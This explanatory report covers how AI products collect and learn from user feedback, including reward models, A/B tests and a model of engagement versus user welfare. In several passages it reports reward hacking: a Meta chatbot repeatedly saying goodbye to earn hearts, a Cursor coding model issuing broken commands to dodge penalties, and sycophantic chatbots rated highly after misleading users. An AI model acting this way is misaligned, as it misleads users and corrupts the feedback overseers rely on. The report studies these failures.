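# User feedback and user values in AI applications: how interfaces collect feedback, and what happens when products optimise for engagement

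## What user feedback is and how an AI product learns from it

User feedback is information about how well a product's output suited the person who received it. AI applications such as chatbots, social media feeds and shopping assistants gather it through buttons, forms, survey questions, text boxes and records of what people do. Companies use it to decide which posts to show, train the models behind their products and redesign their pages. They also pay trained annotators to judge outputs against written guidelines, but feedback from users costs less, arrives in far greater volume and may represent the public better, according to *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026). However, a piece of feedback captures one act at one moment, while the company usually wants to know something broader, such as whether the product met a need or served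 what the person cares about.

### One request, followed through a product

Suppose a woman asks a cooking app's chatbot for a pasta dinner. The app responds with a recipe and a row of videos. She might open a video, press thumbs-up, answer a pop-up question, type that the dish should be vegan, or close the app. The app stores her reaction with the request and the response.

The record has no effect until the company uses it, which it can do in three ways. The ranking algorithm, which decides which videos appear and in what order, can move the video the user opened further up. Engineers can train the chatbot's model on many thousands of such records. Designers can also change the interface, for example by adding a "vegan" switch beside the text box.

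*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a working example from the code editor Cursor. The editor predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts with the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company trains it on which suggestions people accept and which they reject, so users give feedback without filling in a form.

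### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is what a user gives on purpose, such as a rating, a comment or a written request. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a product records and interprets, such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. Together, these behaviours measure engagement, or how much people use a product. Researchers draw the line between explicit and implicit feedback in different places. It makes more sense to count a heart reaction or a typed complaint as explicit, because a person who presses a heart means to judge the response, while someone who lingers on a page may not. Some researchers call hearts and complaints implicit because nobody asked for them.

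Few users give explicit feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that only 1–3% of users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and gives this as a reason to look at behaviour instead. The study recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid crowd workers as they read chatbot answers. When the workers compared two answers side by side, software that saw only the text predicted their choice about 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Adding the mouse and gaze records raised this to 64%, which still left more than a third of the predictions wrong. Reading habits also varied widely. Some people read steadily to the end, others doubled back, and some barely read the answer at all.

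Each of the cook's possible reactions gives the app different information. If she opens a video, the app learns that the video drew her attention, but not whether she wanted to cook the dish or was puzzled by the picture. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out more generally that clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect their values.

A thumbs-up shows that a user approved of something, but not what. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop between platform staff and academics, gives the example of someone who "likes" a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys. The like might be for the event, the artist or the dress. Similarly, the cook may have liked the dish, the clear instructions or the friendly tone, and she probably hasn't cooked the dish yet.

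With a survey, the company chooses the question and can put it to a random sample, which can include people who never use the feedback buttons. But the answers depend on the wording. The workshop's participants had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. They also found it hard to get anything other than a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. For example, nearly everyone would probably answer "Was this recipe worth your time?" with a 4.

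A written request such as "It should be vegan" is the most informative of the four because it specifies exactly what to fix. But it doesn't show whether she is always vegan or has a guest tonight, or whether other people who ask for pasta would want the same. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses this example to distinguish personal taste from corrections that apply to everybody. When a model sorted complaints from real conversations for the paper, it classed 47.9% as corrections that apply to everybody.

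Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from written complaints. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chatbot conversations. Users often complained or corrected the model, especially later in a conversation. They rarely praised it, and sometimes praised it for the wrong thing, such as helping them get round its safety rules. Training on the content of complaints improved results on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones, and the researchers concluded that user feedback is a noisy signal.

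Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the grading is partly at fault. They asked models to improve a faulty response, once with the user's complaint and once without it. On real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while the smaller model did so in 53% and 26%. Yet when only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge often preferred the other revision. These percentages are uncertain because an AI model also decided what counted as fixed, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with those of human checkers. Agreement was much better on errors the researchers had planted, and complaints helped there too. So a complaint does seem to help a model fix the response it refers to. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) is more optimistic than Liu and colleagues about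 whether such feedback also makes the model better in general. Its method compares how a model would respond before and after seeing the user's follow-up message, then trains the model towards the second version, which raised scores on standard tests.

### How a record changes a ranking or a model

In a feed, the usual method is to predict what a user will do with each item and add up the predictions. In simplified form:

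score = (weight₁ × probability of a click) + (weight₂ × probability of a like) + (weight₃ × probability of a comment) + …

The feed shows the items with the highest scores first. Cunningham and colleagues report that the scoring formulas in real systems often have hundreds more terms, but the weights deserve the most attention because the company uses them to set how much a comment counts relative to a click.

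Engineers change a chatbot by training it, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. They have the model write responses to a prompt. They score each response with reward signals, which are numbers that represent qualities such as correctness, safety or whether users like it. Then they adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeat the process over many prompts.

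No person can score every response in such a process, so a second model usually does it. A reward model learns to predict how people would judge a response. In the standard recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains at length, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model gives each response a score, *a* and *b*, and turns the difference into a probability:

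P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an option's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its Meta AI chatbot using the heart reactions that people can leave on its messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. Meta chose hearts partly as a proxy for continued use, because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. It trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart, then used that model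 to train versions of the chatbot, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The heart reward had a weight of 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one. In both, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3.

The team tested the versions on real users with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and by 28% with the aggressive one. Hearts were rare to begin with, so the 28% gain means roughly 1,280 per million messages, up from 1,000. The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a plausible range from under 1% to about 19%.

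An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so it gives good evidence that the new version caused the difference. That evidence covers only the outcomes the company measures and the period over which it measures them. Tests that decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and that can be too short. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

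### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Meta's hearts are an example. People often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. After training, the share of responses containing "bye" was 0.72% in the ordinary version, 2.0% in the moderate one and 2.8% in the aggressive one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had not finished talking. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Hearts had become less reliable evidence of a good conversation, because they now partly reflected how often the model said goodbye.

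Lambert regards this kind of over-optimisation as unavoidable, because a reward model only approximates what people want, and training pushes the model towards the places where the approximation fails. Cursor's engineers are more hopeful. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model that they update as often as every five hours from users' reactions. The model once learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the company discarded such cases from the training data and so never penalised them. The engineers then began counting broken commands as failures. They argue that real users, who have work to finish, expose such tricks quickly, and that increasing the reward must improve the model "if our reward truly captures what users want". The argument depends on that condition, which may be harder to check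 outside coding. A programmer notices broken code within the hour, but someone who uses a chatbot for company or advice may never find out so clearly that it has failed them.

### Needs, preferences, interests and values

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things that an AI system might follow, and that the measure might therefore track: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. The cook's instruction was "a pasta dinner", and her intention was presumably something she could make tonight. Her revealed preference is what her behaviour suggests she wants, which would be cream if she has opened a cream-sauce video every evening this week. Her stated preference, which is what she says she wants when asked, is for a vegan dish. Her informed preference is what she would want if she knew the relevant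 facts and reasoned well.

Interests concern what is good for a person, whether or not she chooses it. Gabriel includes human needs such as health, nutrition, security and social relationships. User welfare also belongs here, meaning how well a person's life goes, as distinct from how much they use a product or how they rate it. For Gabriel, values concern what is good or bad and what people ought to promote, such as the conviction that animals should not suffer for food. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) finds this definition too vague and defines values more narrowly, as the criteria a person uses in choosing that are not merely a means to something else. By this definition, eating vegan food can be a value for one person and a way to lower cholesterol for another.

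Gabriel has three main objections to following revealed preferences. People want things that harm them, whether through ignorance, through addiction or because they give little weight to the future. They also have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. Finally, people adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so someone with few opportunities may learn to ask for little. Preferences are also hard to infer in practice, because many different sets of wants could explain the same behaviour.

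Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticising stated preferences too. A preference is only an ordering, A above B, with no reason attached. They argue that people construct preferences by assessing the options on each thing they care about, weighing those concerns against one another as far as they can, and then deciding. A record of the decision leaves out the first two steps. If the app has recorded only that the cook chose lentil pasta over carbonara, it cannot tell what to suggest when she has no lentils, because she may have wanted something cheap, vegan or quick. Her preferences may also change as she learns and reflects, which makes it unclear which version a long-term assistant should serve.

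There is also a good case for following users' preferences, because doing so respects their own judgment. A company that overrides them has to decide what is good for its customers, and it may decide badly or in its own favour. Gabriel concedes that even the modest step to informed preferences requires somebody to correct the choices people actually made. Companies can also measure preferences from data their products already hold, but they can't measure well-being from server logs. Han and colleagues add that the usual alternative, the judgment of expert annotators, may not match what ordinary users care about. Tan and colleagues themselves accept that learning from preferences can be appropriate in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how to weigh cost against quality. The defence seems strong when someone wants a recipe, but it weakens as a product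 takes up more of a person's life and begins to shape the preferences it measures.

### The cases that follow

The nine cases below differ in how feedback is collected and in what the company changes. A survey of the feedback forms in 32 AI products shows what companies ask, and a mathematical model examines users whose behaviour does not reveal what they want. Three cases concern rankings: Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed, a comparison of X's feed with what its users say they value, and feeds that people steer themselves. Three concern the training of chatbots: companions trained for longer conversations, experiments with simulated thumbs-up ratings, and the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of truth or their interests. The last concerns interfaces that an AI model generates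 for a single request and that ask people what they want. The report covers this range of products because a failure that appears in a feed, a companion and a general assistant is unlikely to result from one poorly chosen feedback button.

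## How 32 AI products ask their users for feedback

AI products usually ask for feedback with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which often open a short form. Frik and colleagues, a team of academic researchers and eBay employees, described the feedback forms of 32 AI products and asked eBay staff to assess 12 of the products. They then designed their own form and tested it with 13 eBay users.

### What the products ask

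The researchers started from rankings of the most popular websites, apps and AI tools, and kept those with a free version in English. Eight of the 40 products they inspected, including Yelp's assistant and Walmart's customer service, had no feedback form for their AI features. The other 32 were ten general tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five shopping features such as Amazon's Rufus, 11 features in products such as Google Search and Reddit, and six of eBay's own. They compared these 32 on 16 dimensions, such as where the feedback button is, which reasons a user can choose from, and whether the user can withdraw the feedback.

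Almost all the products asked for negative feedback. Fewer asked for positive feedback, and some of those asked for less detail. Many let users judge a single text response, but few let them judge an image or a whole conversation. Ratings of single replies miss chatbot users who liked each reply but regretted the time they spent on the conversation.

In the second stage, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each assessed three products, or six assessments per product. They watched recordings of someone using the form and scored it against 11 usability rules, on a four-point scale from "very poorly" to "very well". One rule was that the button should be easy to find, and another was that the form should invite complaints about bias and harm. The paper doesn't publish the scores, only the finding that general tools and shopping features did about equally well, so readers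 can't tell which company has the best form.

Some of the 32 products hid the feedback buttons until the user hovered over the response or held a finger on it. Some had a feedback form on the website but none in the phone app. Menus of reasons for the feedback used engineers' language, such as "overactive refusal" and "text rendering", and one offered "Being lazy" without explaining it. The menus always covered the quality of the response but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content, and some put those options a level down, where fewer people would see them.

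Most products also didn't explain who would read the feedback, how much of the conversation was sent with it, or whether it would change responses for that user or for everyone. If there was a privacy notice, it usually appeared after the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and some products had sent the vote by then.

### What a single rating can mean

Suppose the cook gives her pasta recipe a thumbs-down. The recipe may give the wrong cooking time, or be unsafe because it undercooks the kidney beans. It may be accurate but badly phrased, or have taken too long to appear. Or it may contain cream when she asked for a vegan dish. Engineers would fix each problem differently, but the app records the same vote for all of them. Liu and colleagues considered two further explanations for negative feedback: the user's request was poor, or the model refused it, perhaps rightly.

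A menu of reasons recovers some of this information. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, which the public could try in 2022, showed one after every thumbs-down. Users disliked about 3% of the larger version's messages, according to *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Their reasons divide up roughly as follows:

| Reason chosen | Share of dislikes |
|---|---|
| Off topic or ignoring me | 38% |
| Nonsensical or incorrect | 37% |
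| Other | 15% |
| Rude or inappropriate | 5% |
| Looks like spam or ads | 4% |

Meta would not have known from votes alone that its two largest problems were about the same size. But the menu had no suitable option for 15% of the dislikes, and a text box is the obvious way to find out what those users meant.

Other people may also disagree with a user's rating. Paid raters who looked at messages from the smaller version agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes. Some of the disagreement may come from careless clicking, and some from raters not knowing what the users wanted.

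More worryingly, users can give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that has misled them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. They had an AI model flag conversations in which the chatbot might lead someone to believe something false, adopt a judgment that wasn't their own or act against their values. Examples include confirming a user's belief that they are under surveillance, or telling someone to leave their partner. Flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average where the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values. Such users often expressed regret.

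This is only a correlation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious response. But it suggests that people rate such conversations well as long as they haven't noticed a problem. That matters when a company trains a model on the votes, as OpenAI did for the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025.

### A form tested with 13 eBay users

Frik and colleagues designed a feedback interface with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below the AI's response. Pressing thumbs-down opens a form with eight reasons to choose from, an optional text box and a privacy notice. The user can press "Send" straight away or add details first. The thumb then fills with colour, and a thank-you message appears for about six seconds with a link to "Unsend" the feedback.

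The researchers gave each of the 13 buyers and sellers an imaginary problem, such as a biased, inaccurate or offensive response. The participants then used a clickable mock-up to show how they would report it to eBay, thinking aloud.

All participants noticed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons when these were below the response. But some who had a serious or technical problem skipped them and looked for a "report" link or customer support, because they saw the buttons as a simple vote. A company that counts only thumbs may therefore miss some of the most serious complaints. Participants also disagreed about whether they were rating the response or the whole feature.

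Most participants liked having ready-made reasons, and some thought choosing one made a complaint more likely to reach the right team. But "Unsafe" made people think of physical danger rather than harassment, and those who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". Participants also doubted they could judge whether something broke copyright or privacy law. The researchers recommend merging these options into "Offensive or biased", "Inappropriate or harmful" and "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue". The merged options are easier to use but less informative, since a company that receives "Offensive or biased" still has to find out whether the problem was a crude joke or a prejudiced description.

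The other design choices involve the same trade-off between detail and effort. A five-star scale would record more detail than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but one participant found it had "too many shades of gray". Most participants thought attaching a screenshot could be useful, but many said they probably wouldn't bother. Participants welcomed detail that saved them work. They preferred "Left out important info" to "Not what I was looking for", which they felt a thumbs-down already conveyed.

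The final recommendations keep the first step small:

- Put thumbs directly below the response, with a separate "Report a problem" link for serious cases.
- Offer six to eight reasons in plain words, including "Other", and let people choose several.
- Keep the options for bias and harm even if few people use them.
- Make everything after the vote optional, because someone who thinks they have to explain may leave without voting.
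- Say how the user benefits, who will see the feedback and what the company will do with it.

One participant objected that the word "optional" lets people "off the hook". The researchers prefer a vote alone to no vote, which seems right for counting problems, but a vote alone is little help in fixing them. Their form also has much the same questions for everyone, whereas the AI-generated interfaces described later can include new questions for each request.

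These findings all come from a small test at one company. The 13 participants were US eBay users aged 36 to 70, more than half of whom had used the site for over 15 years, and they reacted to imagined problems. All the expert assessors and two of the four authors worked at eBay. An eBay grant supported the other two authors, who ran the user tests themselves to limit bias. A test with 13 people can show that a word is confusing, but it is too small to estimate how many customers would fill in the form.

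The study also didn't measure whether the new form produces better feedback, or whether that feedback produces a better model. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Xu and others (2023), cited by Frik and colleagues, which found that models learned most from a combination of several kinds of feedback. Testing for an improvement is also difficult. The AI judge that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used often undervalued revisions based on users' complaints, so a company that relied on a similar judge could wrongly conclude that its better form made no difference.

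### Who gives feedback

How often users give ratings depends heavily on the product and on whether one counts messages, conversations or people. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks and rated 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations. BlenderBot 3 users rated about 5% of its messages and 19% of conversations, and 31% of users gave at least one rating, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). The BlenderBot figures cover only people who agreed to share their data, and many had probably come to try out an experimental chatbot, whereas the developers had work to finish.

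Nam and colleagues found more feedback in the messages developers were already typing. An AI model classed about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive, which gave about 13 times as many signals as there were thumbs ratings. Human checkers agreed with 75% of its labels in a sample. Negative conversations were also the longest, at about ten turns, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones. A company that treated length as a sign of interest would have counted some of this frustration as success.

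The people who do respond are unlikely to be typical users. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They sought out people who had given feedback, so their finding that 76% had used the thumbs buttons doesn't describe users in general. Effort made a difference within this group, as only 152 of the 400 people who had used the thumbs had ever added a written comment. People who had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written one. Among 78 respondents who had given no feedback, about a third didn't know they could.

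Cooper and Zafiroglu also asked the 152 writers why they had last commented. In a count that gave double weight to a person's main motive, contributing to AI development scored 159 and reporting a technical problem scored 74. Social or ethical concerns scored 32, the lowest of the motives listed. The researchers argue that the form encourages this pattern because each user comments alone on a single response, and can't discuss it with others or revise the comment later. A teacher who worries about what ChatGPT does to homework has no particular response to complain about, and people who don't use the product can't use its form. The researchers would rather companies held continuing discussions with the public about what these systems are for.

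The argument is plausible, but the survey can't separate the effect of the form from what users care about. ChatGPT's form already had a checkbox for harmful responses, and nobody compared it with a different design. The eBay test offers some support, since people with serious complaints looked for another way to make them.

Who gives feedback and what they complain about may also change over time. The share of rated Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The model may have made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people complained about those and other conversations made up more of the total. The researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from changes in the conversations and how much from changes in who was rating them.

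### Whose preferences an average hides

Even if everyone voted, an average score could hide a minority's low ratings. Suppose 90 people give model A 80 points and model B 74, while ten others give A 30 and B 74. A has the higher average, 75 to 74, although it serves those ten people badly.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, looked for such differences among 1,500 people from 75 countries. The researchers asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers converted each rating to a score from 1 to 100.

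The rankings varied with the participants and the subject. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, while Mistral 7B, a small French model, ranked seven places higher among African participants. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because rankings based on only 100 people varied widely and most regions included few countries.

The researchers then simulated choosing a model by drawing groups of 100 from their US sample and taking the model each group rated highest on average. They checked how well that model suited everyone else. When all 100 were white, the chosen model tended to suit the US population slightly better on average than a representative group's choice, but it suited non-white people worse.

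Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite when it appeared beside three others chosen at random, so most people would have preferred a different one. The participants were English-speaking paid survey-takers, and the models date from 2023 and were instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer. The exact figures will therefore not carry over to current products, but the problem with averages doesn't depend on them.

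Votes also can't record a preference for something the model never offers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which covers five countries, found that people's preferences vary far more than the default responses of a range of models. If all the responses on the screen are similar, a person who wanted something different can only choose the least bad response.

Kirk and colleagues recommend being open about individual disagreements before deciding how to combine ratings. A company can only do that by group if it knows who is voting. Frik and colleagues suggest collecting demographic details from people who give feedback, but this would add personal questions to a form that most people already skip.

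## A model of users whose behaviour does not show what they want

Most users skip the feedback form, so companies learn about them mainly from their behaviour. That behaviour is misleading when people do things they would rather not do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a feed to a party where a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will move it out of reach. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had held salad.

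The researchers turn this into a mathematical model of a feed. They assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, and leave out advertising revenue, to show that good intentions don't remove the problem.

### Two selves and one session

The model splits a user into an impulsive self (system 1) and a reflective self (system 2). If the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app.

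Four numbers describe the situation:

- *p*, or "moreishness", is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.
- *q*, or "span", is the probability after each item that the reflective self is still interested in more.
- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time an item takes.

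Suppose the cook from the earlier example opens her app's video feed to look for dinner ideas. In the first phase of her session, she still benefits from watching. She watches one video for certain, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on, for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) videos. Each is worth *v* to her and requires her to give up *W*, so this phase is worth (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*). The impulsive self makes no difference yet, because she would have carried on anyway.

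The second phase starts when she has had enough. She now leaves at the first video that fails to hook her. She watches at least one unwanted video with probability *p*, at least two with probability *p*², and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*). She gains nothing from these and loses *W* on each. Putting the phases together gives:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

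Utility here means the user's welfare as the reflective self judges it. The reflective self takes its own weakness into account, so if the expected utility of a visit is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

### Why the same session length can mean opposite things

Let *W* be 1 and *v* be 2. The table shows what happens to the cook as the videos change.

| Moreishness (p) | Span (q) | Videos watched | Utility |
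|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

In the first four rows only moreishness rises, and every extra video lowers the cook's utility by one. In the last row the videos are not moreish, but they stay interesting for longer. The company sees her watch ten videos in both of the last two rows, although compared with never opening the app, she is no better off in the fourth row and better off by 10 in the last.

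If moreishness rises even slightly above 5/6, she quits, and her session length falls from ten to zero. A company that raised moreishness step by step would see engagement improve in test after test until its users suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with zero utility. They suggest that this is why people who announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

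Moreishness can still be worth having if it comes with better content. Suppose that funnier videos are both harder to leave and more valuable, so that *v* is 2 + *p*. With *q* at 0.8, the cook's utility is highest, at about 6.5, when *p* is about 0.55, compared with 5 when *p* is zero. She then watches 6.2 videos on average. But her sessions are longest when *p* is about 0.9, where she watches 14.5 videos and her utility falls to zero.

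Engagement can also be misleading when nobody is hooked. If the app stretches one cooking lesson over several videos, *q* might rise to 0.9 while *v* falls to 1.2. With *p* at zero, the cook watches ten videos instead of five, and her utility falls from 5 to 2. In this model, the content with the longest sessions can differ from the content that is best for the user only if it is more moreish, or if it lasts longer and offers less value per item. Where no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility. The model therefore gives a company a reason to find out what kind of content it has, but not to ignore engagement everywhere. The same question arises for conversation length, which some developers of companion chatbots have used as a training target.

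### Evidence that could separate the two cases

Session length doesn't show what users want, so the company needs other data. It could ask people how much time they want to spend and compare this with how much they actually spend. At *p* = 0.8 the cook wants to watch five videos and watches nine. The gap of four equals *p*/(1 − *p*), so the company can work out *p* from it. But minimising the gap would be a mistake, because people who never open the app have no gap, and in the example with funnier videos the cook is best off watching slightly more than she wanted.

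The company can also ask people how satisfied they were after a session and check whether satisfaction rises with session length. If *q* is larger than *p*, very long sessions are mostly due to interest, so utility eventually rises with length, whereas it eventually falls if *p* is larger. Satisfaction that rises at first and then drops would suggest content that is valuable but hard to leave. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, but a modest number of answers may be enough, because the company only needs to learn where it can trust the clicks.

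The number of people who visit is another clue. Suppose the cook has a neighbour who is like her except that his evenings are slightly more valuable, with a *W* of 1.2. At *p* = 0.5 they each watch six videos. At *p* = 0.8 the neighbour's expected utility is −0.8, so he stays away, while the cook watches nine. The average session among visitors has gone up by half, but total viewing has fallen from 12 videos to nine. A company that measures only visitors would count this as a success. Even one that measures everybody might miss the fall in a short test, since people may need time to learn that they regret their visits.

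### Autoplay, breaks and rows of thumbnails

In the model, autoplay raises *p* because it removes a moment at which the reflective self could take back control. A suggested break lowers *p* by adding such a moment, which gives users who are merely hooked a chance to leave and lets those who are still interested carry on. Breaks slightly lower the average value of a feed, so they do little good where moreishness is already low, but they may do a lot where it is high.

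Breaks and autoplay can also serve as tests. If many users leave right after a break, the feed was probably keeping people after they had had enough. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such conclusions depend on the designer's intuition about what a feature does, which the behavioural data can't supply.

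*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned 76 American Netflix users to turn autoplay off or leave it on for 10 to 17 days, and compared their viewing with the previous six months. Turning autoplay off reduced viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day and shortened sessions by 17 minutes. The pause between episodes grew by about 24 seconds, and the time between sessions didn't change.

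The model predicts this result if a short pause lets people notice that they want to stop. But without autoplay, viewers also have to find the remote control, so some may have given up an episode they would have enjoyed. The participants were regular users who had never switched autoplay off, and before the study they generally felt in control of their viewing. They were split on whether autoplay is worth having, although they gave their views without knowing the results. So the experiment is good evidence that autoplay makes people watch more, but it doesn't show how much of the extra viewing they would have preferred to avoid.

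Showing more thumbnails on a page gives the reflective self a better best choice, but it also makes it more likely that one of them hooks the impulsive self. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five does is 67%. Choosing the number of options by engagement therefore tends to produce more than is best for the user, although the model also allows a case where the user would be better off with more options than would maximise engagement.

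### Users who try to teach the algorithm

The users in this model can only stay or leave, but many real users try to influence what they get. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The listener's reflective self decides whether to play a recommendation, and her impulsive self decides how long she listens. The algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will keep her listening longest.

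She could teach it to play calm music by refusing the singer's songs, but each refusal costs her something she would have enjoyed. In the hardest case, where other listeners' habits pull the algorithm towards the singer, refusing pays off only if she looks far enough ahead:

number of recommendations she must look ahead > b/(b − a)

Here *b* is the reward from calm music and *a* is the reward from the singer. If these are 10 and 8, she has to care about more than the next five recommendations. A listener with a shorter horizon gives in, and the algorithm keeps playing the singer. The closer the two rewards are, the longer the horizon she needs.

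A small "not interested" button would help, and the nuisance of pressing it makes the signal believable. If the nuisance of a press is set at 1 and the singer's songs hold her attention twice as long as calm music does, the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5, because she can now show what she wants without refusing every song. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who wants a short answer from a chatbot that charges by use. Shirali's model assumes that people know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm already has a correct model of how users behave, so the thresholds are best read as showing what makes steering harder or easier, and they don't predict how many clicks a real feed would need.

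### Is the reflective self the true one?

Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. This seems right for the guest who wants the chips taken away. It is less obvious for someone who plans an evening of serious documentaries, watches comedy instead and is glad of it the next morning. What people want on reflection can include what they feel they ought to want. In the model, any time spent after the reflective self is "done" is also a pure loss, even if the user needed to rest.

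*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models users' choices without dividing each person in two. Each item has an enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal. People choose by a weighted mixture of the two, and they can always choose something outside the platform. For example, one of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a nearly four-hour film, from Netflix's old DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

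Some invented numbers show why this matters for recommendations. Suppose a viewer gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation a weight of 0.6.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Overall pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lawrence of Arabia* | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Nature documentary | 7 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Sitcom | 4 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Scrolling on a phone | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |

If the service recommends only the great film, the viewer scrolls on the phone instead. If it offers the documentary and the sitcom together, the viewer picks the sitcom. The best recommendation is the documentary alone, which is just tempting enough that the viewer watches it rather than scrolling. For a student with an exam in the morning, it may be best to recommend nothing.

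To estimate enrichment, the researchers assume that people give it more weight when they rate an item than when they choose one. In simulations and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, their method did better than methods that ignore temptation. But enrichment can't be observed directly, so the result depends on that assumption. The assumption is plausible for films, which people rate after watching them, but looks weaker for chatbots, whose users may give a thumbs-up to a conversation that has misled them.

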